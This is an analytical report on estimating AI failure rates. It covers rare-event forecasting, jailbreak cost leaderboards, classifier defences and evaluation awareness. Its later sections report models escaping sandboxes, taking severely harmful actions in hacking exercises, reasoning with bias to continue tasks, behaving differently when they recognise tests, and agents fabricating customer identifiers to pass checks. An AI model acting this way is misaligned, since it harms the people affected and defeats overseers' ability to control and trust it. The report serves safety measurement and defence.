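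Finding and fixing faults before release helps, but with diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and developers can only gain confidence that it hasn't through another long run without failures. The same applies when a developer retrains a model after each new jailbreak.

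Aircraft makers overcome the limit by starting with other evidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if design reviews and analysis justify 95% confidence that a system contains no dangerous faults, $n$ hours without failure can support a prediction of about $10n$ more. A manufacturer can also begin with a few aircraft and use their first year of service to justify a larger fleet. However, the initial confidence depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. The tenfold prediction may therefore not be justified for AI systems.

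A developer's track record is a weak substitute. Assuming no prior knowledge of the success rate, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance of another success after $n$ successes in a row as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight sufficiently safe models, the ninth would have a 90% chance of being sufficiently safe, provided it resembled the others. That estimate is probably too high for a new model with abilities its predecessors lacked.

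### Forecasting from the worst cases

A test that records only pass or fail gives little information. Two requests may both be refused even though one has a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding on the next attempt and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, and use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest values among many more requests. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from a century of river levels.

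The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of requests expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies the straight line. With 1,000 test requests, a developer can see how much riskier the top 0.1% are than the top 1%. The developer can then extend the line to the top 0.001% to forecast how risky the riskiest request among 100,000 will be.

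Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for this test, the figure was 72%. The average error was about fiftyfold, which means a minority of forecasts missed very badly. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than just the highest.

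Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. That takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way of conveying the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

The forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase in requests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of requests, but they could not check this. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and no attacker adjusted a request after seeing a refusal. The method is therefore better suited to predicting what a growing number of similar users will encounter than what a determined adversary will find.

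Researchers are also trying to make models easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a training method that reduces errors in forecasts of a model's highest risk scores. The method adjusts the model on a task only when this would also lower that task's risk score, because otherwise a model could become predictable by getting consistently worse.

### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

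A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 may take about a million ordinary samples to measure well, and nearly all of those are harmless answers that provide little information. Several new methods focus more of the effort on informative answers.

Angell and colleagues do this by making a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They alter its internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample answers from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. For $k$ sampled answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the estimated failure rate is

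$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

The savings let the researchers test how much wording matters. They had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. One question about spreading hostility to foreigners had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. Its worst paraphrase had a 28% chance. The researchers' 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm the first number, but the rate for one wording is clearly a poor guide to the rate for a topic. Estimates from many wordings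 were more useful, and those from 30% of the paraphrased requests reliably predicted the worst risk among the other 70%.

Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate without the unsafe copy. Their method starts many answers from the original model, each with an equal share of the total probability, and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished answers by signals inside the model that may indicate how they will end. It then copies answers in rare, promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the shares so that each group keeps the same total. The final shares of the harmful answers add up to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes individual estimates noisier.

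For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break one improbable event into a series of more probable stages and multiply their probabilities. They estimated rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only for a single output word from very small models. They also found that some existing methods never find an example of the rarest events and so estimate exactly zero, while another tends to overestimate. They suggest choosing between methods according to which mistake would do more harm. Auditors assessing catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

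These methods need access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can use them on a commercial model only if its developer cooperates. The experiments also tested the model alone, without filters. A developer could in principle count an answer as a failure only if it also got past the filters, which would bring the estimate closer to the residual failure rate.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

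A failure rate is an awkward measure for deliberate misuse because nobody can randomly sample future attackers. Testers can instead record how many expert hours, or how much money, it takes to break a system. This lets the testers adapt their attacks, as a real attacker would.

A universal jailbreak is a reusable way past a model's safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Finding one may take weeks, but reusing it takes almost no effort, so the discovery time applies only to the first attacker and not to people who copy the method. If a team fails to find one, the time it spent is only a lower limit on the time needed. If a team works for 100 hours without success, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give even odds of success in the next 100. The formula assumes a constant chance of success, but a team that learns from its failures should do better over time.

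The cost also depends on the attacker's tools. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could spend a fixed budget on requests written by a strong model, or on 10 to 100 times as many from a cheaper one. Neither choice was always better. Their forecasts were right about which option was more effective 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two differed most. A reported cost is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states who attacked, with what help and for how long.

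### Combining measurements of several layers

A quantitative risk model divides a harmful outcome into steps and estimates each one separately. Suppose that 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. The input filter misses 5% of the attempts, the model answers 10% of those, and the output filter misses 20% of the answers. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1%, or one success a year.

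The advantage grows as failures become rarer. If three steps fail independently and each lets through one case in a hundred, the combined rate is one in a million, yet a developer can measure each step with a few thousand tests. The difficulty is again that failures can be correlated. If the developer in the example had measured the output filter on typical harmful answers instead of the ones that reach the filter, the developer might have found a miss rate of 2% and predicted one success every ten years.

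Littlewood and Strigini also point out that engineers usually derive such a model from the system's design, so it leaves out failures the designers did not foresee. For example, an attacker might reach the AI model through an older product that has no output filter, and the calculation would not include that route. A risk model is useful for finding which layer contributes most to the risk, but its estimate of the total risk can be far too low.

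### When tests do not resemble real use

The $3/n$ rule requires tests that represent real use, and many safety tests are unrepresentative by design. OpenAI builds some of its test sets from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not describe average traffic. Those rates probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Tests on a fixed set of known jailbreaks may understate how often attacks succeed, because real attackers change their approach when one fails. Passing a million tests against last year's attacks puts no upper bound on the success rate of a new attack.

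Replaying real work gives a more representative sample, and OpenAI does this with its employees' coding tasks. To test Astra, the company took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the model produce a new one with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) as seriously misaligned. When a judge model had to pick the real work from pairs of real and replayed work, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. OpenAI still regards the result mainly as evidence about internal use, since its customers may ask for different things.

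A representative test can also go out of date. If a developer retrains the model, loosens a filter or adds a tool, the earlier results describe a previous version of the system. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that a system can change in relevant ways even without an update. An agent with persistent memory may store misleading text in one session and treat it as reliable in a later one. They recommend testing whole sequences of interactions, which reduces the number of independent tests a developer can run.

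### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder problem because it can make even a realistic-looking sample misleading. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown signs of it in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Later models often show more. In Apollo's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At its maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

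Anthropic's system cards from June 2026 describe the same difficulty. They report significantly more voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not always put into words. A fall in voiced awareness is therefore hard to interpret. Apollo found voiced awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the awareness might only have become less visible.

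If a model recognises half of its $n$ tests and always behaves well in those, only the other half provide information, and the upper bound on its failure rate after a clean result doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$. Even $6/n$ is optimistic if models recognise the strangest scenarios most easily, since those may be the ones that test for the most serious failures. If a model recognises every test, a clean result provides no upper bound.

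Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra attacked outside software projects in some simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the exercises would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use.

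Developers can check whether their results depend on cases in which a model recognised the test. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had voiced this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This strengthens the comparison between the two models, but it cannot remove cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

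### Errors in counting failures

Developers rely on automated graders because people cannot read millions of answers. When failures are rare, even a grader that seldom makes mistakes can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. About ten of every eleven flags will then be false. Similarly, apart from artificial tests of the monitor, every flag in OpenAI's most severe category of misalignment has been a false alarm. People can review the flags and discard the false ones, but they will not see the failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a test that finds none is twice what it would be with a grader that misses nothing.

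The failure rate also depends on whether blocked attempts count as failures. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models control of a simulated bank account with a $1,000 limit on each transfer. The rules also prohibited splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. In one version, the software blocked prohibited transfers, and in another it let them through. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases when the software blocked prohibited transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when it did not.

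The two percentages come from separate conditions, so they do not show that the block stopped half of the attempts. They also apply to only one model and one type of task. But they show why a developer needs to count both attempted and completed violations. If the block worked perfectly, no violations would be completed, but the model would still attempt them in most cases. Anyone who later removed the block, or connected the model to a bank that had no such block, would see a much higher failure rate.

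### What a stated failure rate should include

Published figures often lack the information needed to interpret them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that Astra's system card did not give even the number of test items for one of its benchmarks on factual errors. Without that number, nobody can calculate an upper bound. A residual failure rate that a regulator or court could use would specify:

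- **The failure:** what behaviour counts, how severe it must be, and whether blocked attempts count.
- **The unit:** whether the rate is per request, task, attacker or user, and how many attempts each attacker had.
- **The numbers:** how many tests the developer ran, how many failed, and the upper bound, even when no test failed.
- **The cases:** where they came from, how closely they match real use, and whether attackers could adapt.
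- **The system:** which version of the model the developer tested, on what date, and with which safeguards switched on.
- **The grading:** who or what identified failures, and how often the grader misses them or raises false alarms.
- **Evaluation awareness:** how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and whether the result changes without those cases.

For instance, a developer might report no serious failures in a million requests drawn at random from October's traffic, with a named version of the model and all filters active. If its graders miss 10% of serious failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3.3 per million requests. The developer would add that this figure covers only ordinary users in October, and that it would need a separate test for attackers who adapt.

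## How well do combined safeguards hold against deliberate misuse?

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to break the safeguards on the leading models of four companies. It broke the safeguards on two of the models for a few hundred dollars or less, but none of its attacks worked on the other two.

For the test in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 requests in each.

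To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and kept it only if it worked on at least half of them. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that the researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts in total.

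| Measure | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak, random attacks | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of finding one in a single domain other than biology | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
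| The same estimate for biology | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. The test conditions differed slightly because the researchers first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting. Less reasoning generally makes a model easier to break, so this difference does not explain why those two models resisted the attacks.

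### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 is what the researchers spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. In its announcement, FAR.AI describes $58 as enough to extract harmful information across every domain. The technical report supports the narrower claim that $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology.

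FAR.AI also gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone. Timm and colleagues' other method estimates the cost to an attacker of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably, and it discounts near-copies of the same idea. By that method, a cyber jailbreak costs $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed. Both methods rank the models in the same order, and that ranking is much firmer evidence than any individual price.

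The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit, not a price anyone has paid for a jailbreak of Fable 5. If a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of this kind, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much. The limit is the same wherever the search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it mainly reflects how much testing the researchers did. None of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak. If we treat them as a simple random sample, the $3/n$ rule implies that up to 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

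The test also left out the most capable attackers. Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance and excluded automated methods that adjust an attack after each refusal, because those methods are expensive to run at scale. Such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

Other choices lowered the count of jailbreaks. In a check against 600 human judgments, the automated graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be recorded as working on about 69% and would not count as universal.

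The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. This matters because some jailbreaks make a model less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two jailbreaks Anthropic's researchers tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so it would be unwise to count it as a safeguard.

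### Longer conversations and newer models

For *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, tested fifteen closed models with single messages and with attacks that continued over several turns. Depending on the model, 2.19% to 64.91% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 7.89% to 88.30% of attacks over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-message rate, but its rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% over several turns. GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74% to 24.68%.

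Longer attacks were not always more successful, and all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted them better than shorter ones. Switching on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by nearly 45 percentage points, but someone using a product built on the model would not see whether it was on. Cisco's rates and FAR.AI's counts measure different things, since getting one successful answer is much easier than finding a method that works on most of a domain.

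A newer model may be better defended than its predecessor in some domains but not in others. In FAR.AI's test, expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

F5, another security vendor, runs a different test. In its *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (August 2026), Fable 5 entered the security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A later ranking on F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* page puts Grok 4.7 third and Fable 5.1 seventh. This change is a reason not to assume that July's results still describe each company's current product, though it does not establish that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test.

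### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its results alongside a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered attack of the types tested can reliably get usable help from a model in the five domains. Every defence needed to meet the standard is publicly described, and more than one leading developer already uses such defences in its products. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the user's input, the model's reasoning, its internal activity and its output, along with training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions.

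The standard is deliberately one-sided. Failing it means a model lacks protections that competitors have, which may matter to a court deciding what reasonable care requires. But a model that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks or to requests in other domains, and it may fail in ways that involve no misuse at all.

The results for biology suggest that effort explains much of the difference between companies. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both withstood the random attacks in biology but failed in the other four domains. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode about the leaderboard, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave attributes this partly to developers having started with biology, since safeguards take about a year of refinement before they are ready for use. He says harmless and dangerous questions are also easier to tell apart in biology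 than in chemistry, where the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

### What classifiers add

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on adding filters to a safety-trained model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added an input and an output classifier to a Claude model, both trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

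The filters therefore stopped most of the attempts that got past the model's own training, but those were known kinds of attack. Anthropic also pays outside testers to look for new ones, and Cunningham and colleagues report the results for four versions of the system. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

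| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| A check on the model's internal activity that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

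The four universal jailbreaks found in the first version took testers an average of 27 hours each, by their own estimates, and the one found in the second version took 100 hours. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the last version, testers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

This is a good record, but it does not show that each version is safer than the one before. If the last version had been no better than the first, the testers would have expected to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, even on the generous assumption that attempts are independent. Although the third row shows zero, experts working outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

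The last version is strong partly because its layers differ. The check on the model's internal activity and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary classifiers, at lower cost. Gleave is more cautious about these internal checks because several defences that rely on the same internal activity can fail together.

### The cost in refused requests

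These filters also block some harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues' system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 260, and increased the computing required by 23%. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest version in the table would have refused about one request in 2,000, a large improvement. At that rate, a service with 2.5 billion messages a day would still refuse 1.25 million of them daily, presumably most by mistake.

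More capable models can require stricter filters, which undo some of this progress. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, the system classed this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

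Gleave thinks a wide margin can work in biology but not in cybersecurity, because malicious code can closely resemble ordinary system software and AI companies earn much of their money from coding. Refusals can also weaken defenders. According to Gleave, when OpenAI investigated a security incident in 2026, the closed models refused to help with the analysis, and the company had to use an open one.

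One way to reduce this drawback is to give different users different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes selling one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This spares approved researchers many refusals, but the system's safety then depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

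Account controls also have weaknesses. Anthropic does not allow people in China to open accounts, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers make such bans easy to avoid. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make it expensive to keep replacing banned accounts and would not require users to prove who they are.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Jailbreaking was getting harder, however. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. By mid-2026, Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to get past the safeguards of the best-defended models, those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

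These times do not form a single trend, because they come from different testers who defined success differently. They also depend on tools that keep improving. In 2026 Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack of the adaptive kind that FAR.AI left out of its test. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that an open-source pipeline that blocked every standard attack failed 71% of the time against one aimed at the whole pipeline.

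Developers describe their own safeguards in similarly qualified terms. Anthropic concludes in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and OpenAI reported a similar result for GPT-6 Astra. These statements don't rule out jailbreaks that are less severe or that nobody has discovered yet.

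### Disagreements about severity

Whether a safeguard has failed can depend on who judges the result. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within days a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said this was not a real jailbreak.

A second case had larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented, and in one instance to write code that exploited a vulnerability. On June 12 the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

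Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the failure was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

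A government considered a bypass serious enough to withdraw a product, while the developer considered it a harmless intrusion into its safety margin. Gleave describes a similar difference between developers. One treats a universal jailbreak from FAR.AI as an emergency, while another replies that fixing it is not on its roadmap. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

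Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it allow?
- How much skill and repetition does it need?
- How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A published jailbreak that works on the first attempt could score high on the last two even if it helps with only a few tasks. Adding these scores would make a count of jailbreaks better reflect residual risk, though a developer grading its own failures has an interest in the result.

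### Why a higher price can prevent most misuse but not all of it

Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help from a model, and 990 of them would give up after a day. A safeguard that takes three weeks to break would stop those 990, while one that takes ten minutes would not. The stronger safeguard may still not stop the other ten. A developer could then report a 99% reduction in misuse while a tester reports that the model can be broken, and both would be correct.

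The ten who remain are likely to be the most skilled and best funded, so they may account for far more than 1% of the harm. If one of them publishes the method, the other 990 can use it until the developer blocks it, so protection also depends on fast repairs. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, but it knew about the technique only because the finders reported it.

Gleave worked on attacks of this kind for a decade and long believed that defenders would lose. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one important case, where an attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation. For the attack to succeed, the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep helping with it for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. Even with this advantage, defenders may not stop every attack. Anthropic, whose safeguards did as well as any in FAR.AI's test, considers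 it "probably impossible" to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

An attacker refused by Fable 5 can also try Grok 4.5, so the public's protection depends heavily on the safeguards of the least protected model that can do the job. One company's safeguards may reduce misuse of its own product by much more than they reduce misuse overall.

### When the weights are public

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights (its parameters), so anyone can download the model and run it privately. A user can then run it without the input filters, output filters and account monitoring. Only the training remains, and a user with modest technical skill can change that too. The developer cannot recall or repair the copies that people already have.

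FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and, according to Gleave, has never needed more than a few hours to break one. It left these models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. In FAR.AI's own study, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to write many of the harmful test requests.

The most promising safeguard for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the models never learn it. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and independent researchers have found that the approach works. It is not yet common practice, which Gleave attributes to developers' reluctance to alter the most expensive stage of building a model. It is also less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge an attacker needs is also needed to write good software.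 Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best safeguards in FAR.AI's test, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

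## How often do models misbehave unprompted, in tests and in real use?

Models also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. Published rates of such failures run from less than one in 10,000 to more than four in five, and much of the difference comes from which situations the testers examined. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its completions (continuous pieces of output) and behaving in clearly dishonest ways in less than 0.0002%. But in a test in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where testers supplied the first part of the transcript, the model went on to behave destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

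The low figures are averages over a large amount of work, most of which probably gave the model little reason to misbehave. The high figures come from a situation that testers set up. A company deciding whether to let the model manage its database would need to know how often its own work resembles the test, which neither set of figures shows.

### Training against known failures

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers. The agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They found methods that reduced all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used, in simulated hostile conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

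On deception, human researchers closed 20% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, while the agents closed 85%, which still left 15% open. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each, so the comparison partly reflects how much testing each side could do. The study included only failures that had already been named and had tests before the work began.

After the break-ins described below, Anthropic studied Claude Mythos 5 for "biased reasoning", which means reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on with a task. Anthropic had not been tracking this failure closely. Its researchers took a copy of the model saved midway through training and finished training it with a wider set of alignment exercises. Some such exercises make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting that it cannot be done. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the saved copy averaged about 5.2 for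 biased reasoning, the released model 4.1, and the retrained version 2.8.

Anthropic had a few early exercises like these when training Mythos 5, and it trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, but now calls leaving the exercises out "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

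The researchers also compared models in simulations based on the break-ins. In one hacking exercise, a model could succeed only by going beyond its permitted targets. The researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another party's system. They also used a set of coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

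| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. A model's rate of misbehaviour on one task evidently does not carry over to others. The hacking figures are also likely to be higher than a fixed test would produce, because the AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The two newest models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

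A model that never misbehaves in a test may still do so at a low rate. In a third simulation, modelled on the OpenAI incident described below, none of eight Claude models attacked a simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on flawed exercises that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. The error bar on that figure is about 26% to 52%, which suggests around 50 runs. If each of the eight models had as many runs, its true rate could still be up to 6% by the $3/n$ rule.

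Anthropic is also adapting its tests to include settings with several agents. If one agent's misbehaviour made another's more likely, agents would fail more often in a team than when tested alone.

### What checks on each action cost

A developer can also check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the agent's work. They tested two small open models on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, in 2,970 runs. The rules required an agent to verify a customer's identity before changing anything, to get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction, and never to invent data. In the strictest version, a verifier checked each proposed action against the rules and sent rejected actions back with a criticism.

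According to the abstract, the checks intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. According to the introduction, they intercepted something in 94% of runs, which is a weaker claim. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. When agents completed a task by breaking a rule, the most common problem was that they made up a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. After at least one intervention, GPT-OSS-20B went on to complete 21% of the simpler tasks and almost none of the complex retail tasks. The checks also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

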